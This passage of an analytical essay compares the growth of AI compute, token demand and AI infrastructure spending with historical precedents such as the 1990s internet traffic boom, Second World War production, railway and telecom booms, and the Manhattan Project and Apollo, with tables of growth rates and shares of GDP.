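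Before the crash, forecasts of internet traffic changed, but traffic kept growing at about the same rate as it had since 1997. The Australian company Telstra, one of the few to release official figures, saw its internet traffic almost exactly double each year from 1997 to 2000. After the crash, American backbone traffic roughly doubled again in 2001 and in 2002, reaching 80,000 to 140,000 TB a month in 2002, according to figures from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies in *Internet traffic*.

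A shortage of capacity preceded the glut. Engineers told Odlyzko that this shortage partly caused the sharp slowdown of 1997, since manufacturers could not yet build equipment fast enough for the traffic and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. The industry responded with a burst of construction in 1997 and 1998, which made the claim of explosive traffic growth more believable just as it stopped being true.

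### Supply and demand in AI

Most of the usual AI growth statistics measure supply. Chips sold, installed H100-equivalents and the power of data centres describe how much computing the hardware could do, just as miles of fibre described how much traffic networks could carry. Training compute measures use, but by developers investing in future products. The closest equivalent of internet traffic is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that AI models process for customers.

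Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI computing power with the demand for it. For supply, it estimates how many tokens a second the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips that existed in late 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Producing a token requires both arithmetic and moving data out of memory, and the slower of the two limits the speed. After adjusting its calculation to match 111 benchmark runs on real hardware, Epoch AI estimated 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, which are typical of long programming sessions. It expects this capacity to grow about 3.4x a year.

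Demand seems to be growing about three times as fast. The number of tokens Google processes has risen around 10x a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers.

| Measure | What it describes | Growth factor (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing capacity | Supply | 3.3x |
| Capacity to run a fixed model | Supply | 3.4x |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Use by developers | 5x |
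| Tokens processed, Google or all providers | Use by customers | About 10x |

The growth rates suggest a shortage, but the levels are less clear. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If that total includes input, as Google's figure very likely does, and if inputs are eight times as long as outputs, the world's output is about 560 million tokens a second. That is only 3% of what the Nvidia chips could produce at that length. With demand growing 10x a year and supply 3.4x, demand would take another

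ln(20 / 0.56) / ln(10 / 3.4) = 3.3 years

to catch up. Two things bring the date closer. Many of the chips are busy with training and research, and long requests use far more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For the longest requests, the upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply.

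Epoch AI stresses that these measures of demand are imperfect. A token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from the largest, just as a byte of junk mail counted as much as any other byte. Companies also process many tokens that nobody has paid for directly, such as those in the summaries above Google's search results. And price cuts increase use, so token counts grow faster than demand would at a fixed price.

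There is more direct evidence of scarcity. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

### How far the parallel goes

The growth of AI compute is better documented than the growth of internet traffic was. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had no published measurements behind it after 1996, whereas estimates of AI training compute cover many models, and growth of about 4x to 5x a year has lasted far longer than two years. AI chips are also scarce, while much of the fibre laid in the late 1990s was carrying no traffic when the crash came. A surplus of chips might not last as long as the fibre surplus did. Owners could raise the capacity of installed fibre by replacing the equipment at its ends, which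 added to the glut, but a chip's peak speed is fixed, and a newer generation soon makes it expensive to run by comparison.

Scarcity is weaker evidence of future demand than it looks, however, because the internet had a shortage of capacity in 1997 and a glut three years later. Most buyers of AI chips today, like most buyers of fibre then, are companies preparing for demand they expect. A long queue for chips therefore shows that these companies expect demand to grow, but not that it will. A shortage at one company is also little evidence about the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's 3x. But capital expenditure by the giant cloud companies has only quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Assuming that the whole industry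 is growing as fast as Anthropic would repeat the mistake people made with UUNet.

Separate figures for individual companies make that mistake easier to avoid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use, separate from Epoch's series on chip ownership and sales. Nobody published anything comparable for the backbone companies of the 1990s, most of which kept their traffic secret.

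The tenfold growth in tokens deserves the same suspicion as the traffic figures for 1995 and 1996, because it covers a short period and some of its causes may be one-time changes, such as adding AI to web searches and moving programmers from short questions to agents that read whole collections of code. Odlyzko's check shows that this growth cannot last long unless the computing needed for each token falls drastically. Starting from 5 billion tokens a second in 2026, growth of 10x a year would reach 500 trillion a second in 2031, or about 60,000 a second for every person on Earth. Human limits do not rule this out, since a person with many AI agents, unlike a modem user, does not have to read what they produce. But the number of tokens would grow 100,000-fold in those five years, while capacity to run a fixed model would grow only about 450-fold. Smaller and more efficient models would have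 to make up the remaining factor of about 220, or somewhat less if there is spare capacity now.

If AI companies overbuild, their customers' use of AI could keep growing through the resulting slump, as internet traffic did after 2000. The slump would be more likely to slow the growth of training compute. Internet traffic could grow for years on fibre already laid, but the largest training runs depend on a steady supply of new chips, and developers achieve most of that growth by spending more.

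## Wartime and emergency production

During the Second World War, American factories more than doubled their output of fighter planes three years in a row, and tank output grew even faster. The government bought almost everything they could make, so wartime production shows how fast industry can expand when money is hardly a limit. The number of AI chips sold is growing more slowly. Even unlimited orders might not raise its growth to wartime rates, because chip factories take about three years to build and other kinds of factories can't make the chips.

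### Growth before and after a surge in demand

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. For each case, it gives the yearly growth factor of output before and after the shock. The acceleration is the second factor divided by the first.

| Case | Growth before (per year) | Growth after (per year) | Acceleration |
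|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

Production of American tanks and of recent artillery shells accelerated by the same factor, but tank output grew 4.5x a year and shell output only 1.7x. The growth rate is the figure to compare with AI's. Acceleration helps estimate how much faster an industry would grow if demand for its product jumped.

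Denain and Rivière use it in that way for robots. They put the acceleration at 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output was doubling every 10 months. After a shock of wartime size, it would double every 5 to 8 months. For humanoid robots, a shock at the end of 2027 would raise output from 16,000 in 2025 to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. But when they examined the factories and parts that humanoids need, they found 5 to 10 million plausible and only 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. Building new factories would take much of the first year, and suppliers could not quickly make enough precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force.

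Applying the same acceleration to AI's recent growth rates would count the shock twice, because those rates already include its effect. The computing power of AI chips sold grew about 6x in 2023, just after ChatGPT made chatbots popular.

The growth rate for drones, 1.32x a year, looks too low. Denain and Rivière report that production of FPV (first-person view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera, began in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. The 1.32x rate is close to their trend for drones of all kinds, of which factories produced about 16 million in 2025. It may describe that larger market, in which 2 million military drones make little difference.

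### Aircraft and tanks year by year

Yearly figures for American aircraft and tanks help explain the averages. The aircraft figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of US Army Air Forces statistics. The tank figures, which include other vehicles based on tank designs, come from the Fandom wiki page *American armored fighting vehicle production during World War II*.

| Year | Fighters | Growth | All military aircraft | Growth | Tanks and derivatives | Growth |
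|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,689 | | 6,028 | | 365 | 20x |
| 1941 | 4,421 | 2.6x | 19,445 | 3.2x | 4,021 | 11x |
| 1942 | 10,780 | 2.4x | 47,675 | 2.5x | 26,608 | 6.6x |
| 1943 | 24,005 | 2.2x | 85,433 | 1.8x | 37,198 | 1.4x |
| 1944 | 38,895 | 1.6x | 95,272 | 1.1x | 20,357 | 0.5x |

Fighter output grew 2.2x a year from 1940 to 1944, and growth in each of those years was below the 2.8x average in Epoch's table. Epoch's average must therefore include growth from an earlier year with much lower output. It would fit the years 1939 to 1943 if the United States had made about 390 fighters in 1939, which is plausible, since the armed forces accepted only 28 in January 1940.

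The growth rate for tanks depends even more on the choice of years. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1996) gives 309 tanks for 1940, and *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), a volume of official Army statistics, gives 29,500 for 1943. That is growth of 4.6x a year, so Epoch's 4.47x probably covers the same period, which ends at the peak. In the wiki's series, extending the period to 1944 lowers average growth from 4.7x to 2.7x a year.

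The estimate of growth before the shock is even less reliable. According to Fandom, tank output fell from 150 in 1937 to 18 in 1939, then rose to 365 in 1940. Growth was 1.3x a year if the period starts in 1937 and 20x if it starts in 1939, so the calculated acceleration depends heavily on the start year.

Counting aircraft understates how much the factories expanded, because the average aircraft got heavier. Production rose from 5,865 aircraft in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944, or 1.75x a year, while their total weight rose about 64-fold, or 2.3x a year. The value of output also grew 2.3x a year, from about $280 million to almost $17 billion, even though prices fell. Crawford and Cook's index of Army Air Forces contract prices dropped 43% between January 1942 and August 1945. The amount a dollar bought therefore grew about 1.17x a year, well below the 1.49x for AI chips.

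### Penicillin and vaccines

American penicillin output grew faster than output of any weapon. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* gives 21 billion units for 1943, 1,663 billion for 1944 and more than 6,800 billion for 1945. Output therefore grew 79x in 1944 and 4.1x in 1945. *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war industry, also states that output rose almost 80-fold in 1944. The Board expected manufacturers to make about 400 billion units a month in 1945, and they averaged about 570 billion.

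Much of the first year's growth in penicillin production reflects the tiny starting level. In March 1942 there was only enough penicillin to treat one patient. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which implies output of 0.4 billion units in May 1943.

Penicillin output kept growing after the war. It grew 2.1x a year from 1945 to 1949, when it reached 133,229 billion units. From 1943 to 1949, it grew 4.3x a year. Unlike tanks, penicillin had a large civilian market, which the government fully opened in March 1945.

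Better methods were as important as bigger factories. Researchers at a government laboratory in Illinois found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, raised penicillin yields tenfold. They also found a more productive mould on a cantaloupe from a local market, and other laboratories improved it with radiation. Manufacturers then learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of only on the surface of a liquid. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. At those prices, the value of a year's output rose from about $4 million to at most $133 million, so higher spending accounts for no more than about 40% of the growth in output on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute for AI's largest training runs.

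Production of Covid-19 vaccines also grew from almost nothing. Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make up to 50 million doses in 2020 and made more than 3 billion in 2021, roughly a 60-fold increase. An adult dose contained 30 micrograms of the active ingredient, so 3 billion doses required only about 90 kilograms of it. Demand then fell, and Pfizer's revenue from the vaccine dropped from about $38 billion in 2022 to $11 billion in 2023.

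### What made the growth possible

The American economy could expand arms production quickly because it started out making few arms and had many idle workers. War spending rose from less than 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1944. Even without economic growth, that shift could have multiplied arms production twentyfold. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 0.7 million in 1944. The Institute for National Strategic Studies argues that there was no production "miracle", because total industrial output rose 45% from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38% rise from 1921 to 1924.

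Manufacturers of similar goods could switch to war work. In 1941 the companies building tanks included the carmaker Chrysler and several makers of locomotives and railway cars, according to Time's *Tanks Please*. But conversion was seldom simple. When Ford began making aircraft engines, it already had only about a tenth of the tools it needed.

The industry also needed more factory space, and the government paid for most of it. Floor space for aircraft production rose about 13-fold, from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943. The number of aircraft made rose about 15-fold from 1939 to 1943, so most of that increase came from added space.

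Simple products can need much less preparation. FPV drone makers at first reached large volumes without traditional factories. Production of the insecticide DDT, a simple chemical, rose from 1,000 pounds a month in April 1943 to 2 million pounds a month at the end of 1944.

### What ended it

Few of these cases kept growing above 2x a year for more than three years.

| Case | Years of growth above 2x |
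|---|---|
| US fighters | 3 (1941 to 1943) |
| All US military aircraft | 2 (1941 and 1942) |
| US tanks | 3 (1940 to 1942) |
| US aviation gasoline | 3 (1942 to 1944) |
| US synthetic rubber | Up to 4, judging by the average |
| US penicillin | 2 (1944 and 1945), then 2.1x a year on average to 1949 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 1 (2021) |
| Soviet tanks, artillery shells, FPV drones | None, judging by the averages |

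Crawford and Cook report that the Army's expansion slowed in 1943, at first because of shortages of workers, materials and factory space. The value of its deliveries grew 3.8x in 1942, 1.8x in 1943 and 1.1x in 1944.

By 1944 the armed forces no longer needed more of everything, and they were cutting some orders. Materials and factories were mostly sufficient, and labour was the main shortage. Tank output fell by almost half. Fighter production peaked at 3,534 in March 1944, stayed near 3,000 a month for about a year, and had dropped to 1,266 by August 1945, when Japan surrendered. The War Department cancelled roughly 135,000 contracts from 1943 on, more than half of them in August 1945.

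Production was also hard to restart once it had slowed. The War Production Board had prepared for large cuts in the autumn of 1944, but fighting in Germany proved harder than expected and the military raised its orders again. By then workers had left the war plants, and managers could not quickly replace them.

### The number of AI chips

The number of AI chips sold grew 1.2x between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, more slowly than any of the wartime cases except possibly drones. Over longer periods, the number of chips has grown 1.6x a year in leading AI supercomputers and 1.69x a year in the largest training runs. Those rates are close to the 1.7x for artillery shells and well below the 2.2x for American fighters from 1940 to 1944.

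The number of chips sold probably grew faster in 2023. The H100 is about three times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as the A100, the chip it replaced. The computing power of chips sold grew about 6x that year, so the number sold may have roughly doubled.

As with aircraft, a count can hide growth in the size of each unit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one. Chip factories therefore had to expand their output by more than 1.2x, though how much more depends on the mix of chips sold.

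Increasing the number of chips at the fighters' rate of 2.2x a year would still not be enough to keep training compute growing 5x a year. If new chips also kept improving 1.41x a year, their combined computing power would grow 3.1x a year. Training runs would have to get longer, or use a larger share of the chips, to make up the difference.

### Converting and building chip factories

Converting production is sometimes easier for chipmakers than it was for Ford. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, made the H100 with the same family of processes as several generations of iPhone processors, so it can move production from phone chips to AI chips without rebuilding a plant. But AI chips also need special memory and packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, and a shortage of either can limit output.

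But chipmakers can draw on far fewer outside factories than aircraft makers could. Denain and Rivière expect the supply of robot gears to expand quickly, partly because gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres and do not need clean rooms. Advanced chips require clean rooms and have features measured in nanometres, a thousand times smaller than micrometres, so car plants cannot be used to make them.

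Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* illustrates how much converting factories can speed up production. It estimates that industry might be able to make a billion robots a year in less than five years if car factories switched to robots, compared with 17 years if output started at 10,000 and doubled every year without those factories. The faster path implies growth of at least 10x a year for five years, more than twice the growth rate of American tank production from 1940 to 1943.

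New chip factories also take longer to build than most others.

| Factory | Time from start of work to production |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | 8 months, to the first trial cars |
| Ford, Louisville (conversion to electric vehicles) | 8 to 10 months |
| New robot or car factory in China | Usually 10 to 12 months, 6 to 9 at the fastest |
| New robot or car factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
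| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | About 2 years 8 months |
| TSMC, Arizona | About 3.5 years |

The times for car and robot factories are from Denain and Rivière. Spending more can shorten some of these times, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, predicts very large extra costs for trying to finish factories in weeks.

Even in wartime, new factories took a long time to reach full output. American spending on factory construction doubled in 1941 and again in 1942, then declined after the third quarter of that year. Fighter production peaked about eighteen months later. For chips the delay would be longer. A plant begun in December 2026 would start volume production in the summer of 2029 if it were built as quickly as the Kumamoto plant, or in mid-2030 if it took as long as the Arizona plant. Until then, manufacturers could respond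 to a sudden rise in orders for AI chips only by using plants already built or under way, improving manufacturing yields, and taking capacity from other products.

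## Spending compared with railways, telecoms and state projects

Chip factories take about three years to build, but spending can double within months if companies have the cash or can borrow it. The five largest American cloud companies are on course to invest about 2.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) in 2026, close to the share invested in American railways in the early 1870s. Anthropic, a single AI developer, spends far less, but its compute bill has been growing much faster, at about 4x a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to the share of GDP that British railway investment reached in the 1840s.

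### What the AI industry spends

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists the big cloud companies' yearly capital expenditure and analysts' average forecasts of it to 2030. The table adds growth factors and shares of GDP, assuming nominal US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year after that.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth factor | Share of US GDP |
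|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | 0.5% |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 1.4x | 0.6% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 1.2x | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 1.0x | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.6x | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7x | 1.4% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9x | 2.4% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1,100 billion | 1.4x | 3.3% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1,200 billion | 1.1x | 3.4% |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1,100 billion | 0.9x | 3.0% |
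| 2030 (forecast) | $1,200 billion | 1.1x | 3.1% |

Spending has risen fivefold since 2023, or 1.7x a year, and its growth sped up in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Analysts expect this growth to almost stop after 2027. Their forecasts could easily prove too low, since even the companies' own plans have been too low. In January 2026 the same four companies planned to spend roughly $640 billion that year, and by October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

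#### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Until 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle together produced enough cash to pay for their data centres. From January to September 2026, their capital expenditure of $556.9 billion exceeded their operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs, of $542.9 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). That had never happened before in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

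In June 2026 Epoch AI had projected this crossing for about the third quarter, because capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow only 23%. Epoch AI's trend lines for Alphabet crossed in early 2027, but the company's capital expenditure already exceeded its operating cash flow by the second quarter of 2026. The trend lines for Meta crossed in the third quarter of 2027, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta reached this point in the third quarter of 2026.

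If both rates continued, the five companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027 against a cash flow of $0.9 trillion, and about $2.2 trillion in 2028 against $1.1 trillion. They would need more than $400 billion from other sources in 2027 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2028. They have already freed some cash by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, and they can also use savings, issue shares or borrow. Alphabet raised about $41 billion from shares and debt, and in October Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017.

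All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But the industry now depends on investors' confidence in a way it did not in 2025. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported negative cash flow, although its revenue had beaten expectations.

### AI's share of GDP

Estimates of AI's share of US GDP range from 0.8% to 3.6%, mainly because they measure different things.

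| What is measured | Share of US GDP | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment inside the United States | 0.8% | First quarter of 2026 | Juniewicz |
| All computing infrastructure inside the United States | 1.4% to 1.5% | First quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI, Juniewicz |
| Five cloud companies' capital expenditure worldwide | 2% | First quarter of 2026 | Klein |
| All AI capital expenditure worldwide | 3% | 2026 | Epoch AI |
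| Projected American AI construction | 3.6% | Average for 2025 to 2032 | Van Nieuwerburgh |

The lowest figure is from Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. To calculate it, Epoch AI extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer investment, counts anything above the trend as AI, and adds data centre construction and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts all computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP, double its earlier share. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) instead divides the five companies' worldwide spending, about $150 billion that quarter, by American GDP. Epoch AI's 3% figure is the whole world's AI spending divided by American GDP. That spending is almost 1% of world output.

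All of these measures are imperfect. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, points out that the cloud companies' totals include spending unrelated to AI and leave out much of the capacity they lease. The United States also imports much of the equipment, so the investment adds less to American output than its size suggests.

Juniewicz's measure is the fairest match for historians' railway figures, which also count investment inside one country, but it is out of date. The four companies' quarterly spending rose about 1.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. If AI-related investment inside the United States grew by the same factor, it reached about 1.2% of GDP.

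The highest estimate is a projection in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper. It calculates that one gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $41 billion and projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, six times the power that all AI chips sold through 2025 would draw. Including work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than in any major American boom in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, since an earlier estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh, reported by Columbia Business School, was 2.8%.

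### Railway and telecom booms

The closest precedents for the cloud companies' spending are booms in which many private companies built the same kind of infrastructure at once.

| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Growth on the way up (per year) | Years to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 5% to 7% (1847) | About 2x | 3 |
| US railways | 2% to 3% (early 1870s) | About 1.3x, in miles built | About 4 |
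| US telecoms | About 1.2% (2000) | About 1.25x | 4 |
| AI, investment inside the US | About 1.2% so far | Not available | 3 so far |
| AI, five cloud companies worldwide | 2.4% so far | 1.7x | 3 so far |

British railway companies spent roughly £6 million on construction in 1844 and £44 million in 1847. Their spending therefore grew a little faster than that of the cloud companies since 2023, and it reached at least twice the share of GDP. The share is uncertain because nobody measured GDP at the time. The forum commenter tripletao quotes a history of the boom by Odlyzko, which puts the total at £170 million, close to 20% of a year's GDP, with most of it spent in about four years. That implies an average near 5% of GDP a year. Lower estimates of GDP put the 1847 peak at about 7%.

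Private shareholders paid for the British lines by putting down a small deposit and promising to pay the rest when the company called for it, an arrangement that has a parallel in AI. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising for two more years, because Parliament had approved the lines and shareholders owed the money. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, and companies never built about a third of the approved mileage. The network still grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000 between 1843 and 1850.

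AI companies have made similar promises. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A fall in AI share prices might therefore take a year or two to reduce capital expenditure, although companies can sometimes renegotiate or cancel contracts.

*The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) puts the scale of the US railway boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3% of GDP. Bondholders, many of them European, provided much of the money, and the federal government gave railway companies land. Companies laid roughly three times as much track a year in the early 1870s as in 1867. The boom ended in 1873, when the bank of Jay Cooke, a leading railway financier, failed. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that more than a hundred railways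 went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed. Railway building later resumed, and the network more than doubled again by 1890.

American telecom companies raised their yearly investment from roughly $50 billion in 1996 to $120 billion in 2000, and borrowed heavily to do so. By 2003 they had cut that investment by about half, although internet traffic was still growing fast. As a share of GDP, AI investment in the United States has only just reached the telecom peak, but the cloud companies have raised their spending much faster than the telecom companies did.

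Vanguard reaches a similar result by comparing how much investment in each boom has risen as a share of GDP since the boom began. AI investment's share has risen by about 1.1 percentage points in less than four years, generally a steeper rise than in the four earlier booms Vanguard examines.

#### Borrowing to build

The early AI boom was safer than the telecom boom in one respect, because companies with large profits paid for most of it in cash. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how funding is now shifting from cash flow to debt.

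Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Investors committed $34.5 billion for a separate company to buy chip systems designed by Google and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but required 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which they would recover last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centre projects, and Google has promised to cover some of any missed rent.

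Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, since lenders provided this money for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The evidence is good for sums of this size but weaker for sums ten times larger, because the guarantees come from a few suppliers who would all suffer in the same slump. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also helped their customers borrow in the late 1990s, and lost billions of dollars when those customers failed.

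#### Short-lived hardware

AI chips lose most of their value much sooner than railways or optical fibre. British trains still run on routes from the 1840s, and fibre lasts for decades. Google told investors that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), which compares AI with the telecom boom, finds that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost than it did for fibre.

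If Google's split holds for all the cloud companies, they will buy about $500 billion of servers and networking equipment in 2026. To recover its cost, that equipment has to earn more than $80 billion a year for six years, before interest and electricity. Railway investors could wait much longer to recover their money. Because AI hardware has a shorter life than track, spending the same share of GDP on it also adds less to the lasting stock. If spending levelled off at $1.2 trillion a year, all new servers would be replacing old ones after about six years.

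Computing capacity can keep growing even when spending only replaces old servers, because new servers provide more computing per dollar. At the recent 1.49x yearly gain in price-performance, a dollar buys about 11 times as much computing after six years. A constant budget could support growth of around 1.5x a year, which no railway could achieve by relaying its track.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

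A single AI developer is more like one large project than a whole industry, so it is better to compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. The US government paid for both.

| Manhattan Project | Spending | Growth | Apollo | Spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | | 1962 | $160 million | |
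| 1943 | $344 million | 21x | 1963 | $617 million | 3.9x |
| 1944 | $939 million | 2.7x | 1964 | $2,273 million | 3.7x |
| 1945 | $610 million | 0.6x | 1965 | $2,615 million | 1.2x |
| 1946 | $281 million | 0.5x | 1966 | $2,967 million | 1.1x |

Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked at about 0.4% of GDP each, after two years of growth for the Manhattan Project and four for Apollo. Apollo's budget began to fall in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, and its last mission flew in 1972. The plants that made material for the first atomic bombs kept running for decades.

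Anthropic's compute spending has grown quickly for longer than spending on either project did. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That is roughly what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's prices, but only about 0.13% of today's much larger GDP. OpenAI's spending started higher but is growing more slowly, at 3x a year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would be 0.16% of GDP. Neither company's spending has yet reached half of the state projects' peak share of GDP, though those projects' budgets also covered staff and much else besides equipment.

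The two companies serve customers as well as develop models, so the largest training run is an even closer match for a state project. GPT-6 Astra's training used an estimated 1e27 FLOP, which would take a single H100 chip about 700 million hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 billion, or 0.004% of GDP, about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

The state projects stopped growing because they had the plants, rockets and staff they needed. Their budgets show what a government was willing to pay for one urgent goal, but not the most it could have paid. Total US war spending was 40% of national output in 1944, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's share.

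### Three more years of fourfold growth

If Anthropic's compute bill grew 4x a year from $40 billion, it would reach $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two and $2.6 trillion after three. The table compares these figures with earlier spending peaks and with all revenue from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). That revenue starts near $200 billion a year and is assumed to triple each year.

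| Late in | Anthropic's compute bill (per year) | Share of US GDP | Nearest past peaks | All generative AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | 0.1% | A third of Manhattan or Apollo | $200 billion |
| 2027 | $160 billion | 0.5% | Just above Manhattan and Apollo | $600 billion |
| 2028 | $640 billion | 1.8% | Between US telecoms and US railways | $1.8 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion | 6.9% | British railways | $5.4 trillion |

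If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold each year, it would rise in three years from well below the state projects to the level of the largest railway boom, 6% of today's GDP. Reaching that level would take about three and a half years at OpenAI's growth rate of 3x a year, and more than seven at the cloud companies' 1.7x.

Some of the spending would go to computing in other countries, so it can also be compared with world output, which is almost four times US output. If spending grows 4x a year, it would reach any given share of world output only about a year after reaching the same share of US output.

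Anthropic's own revenue could not cover the bill for long. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. Compute therefore took nearly 60% of revenue, and the company made a small operating loss. If compute spending grows by a factor a each year and revenue by a factor b, spending catches up with revenue after

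ln(68/40) / ln(a/b)

years. With spending growing 4x and revenue 3x, this is 1.8 years, or the middle of 2028. With revenue growing 2x, it is about nine months.

The construction cost is a harder limit, because somebody has to pay it before the rent begins. Repaying Anthropic's $34.5 billion of chip debt over five years at about 6% interest would take around $8 billion a year, or about a quarter of the purchase price. If the same ratio holds for other computing capacity, each extra dollar of yearly rent requires about four dollars of construction. Raising Anthropic's rent from $40 billion to $160 billion would therefore require about $480 billion of new data centres and chips. Quadrupling the rent again would require $1.9 trillion, nearly twice what the world is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and a further quadrupling would require $7.7 trillion. Anthropic could instead rent existing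 capacity from other users, but by 2028 it would need far more than they have.

Existing contracts point to much slower growth. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. If spending started at $40 billion a year and grew only 1.5x a year, it would use up the $448 billion by then. The same amount would not cover two years of growth at 4x. However, the company can sign more contracts, and it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter.

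### Earlier forecasts that cost would end the growth

Two well-known analyses had already applied this kind of arithmetic to AI, and both used OpenAI's 2018 finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 or 3.5 months.

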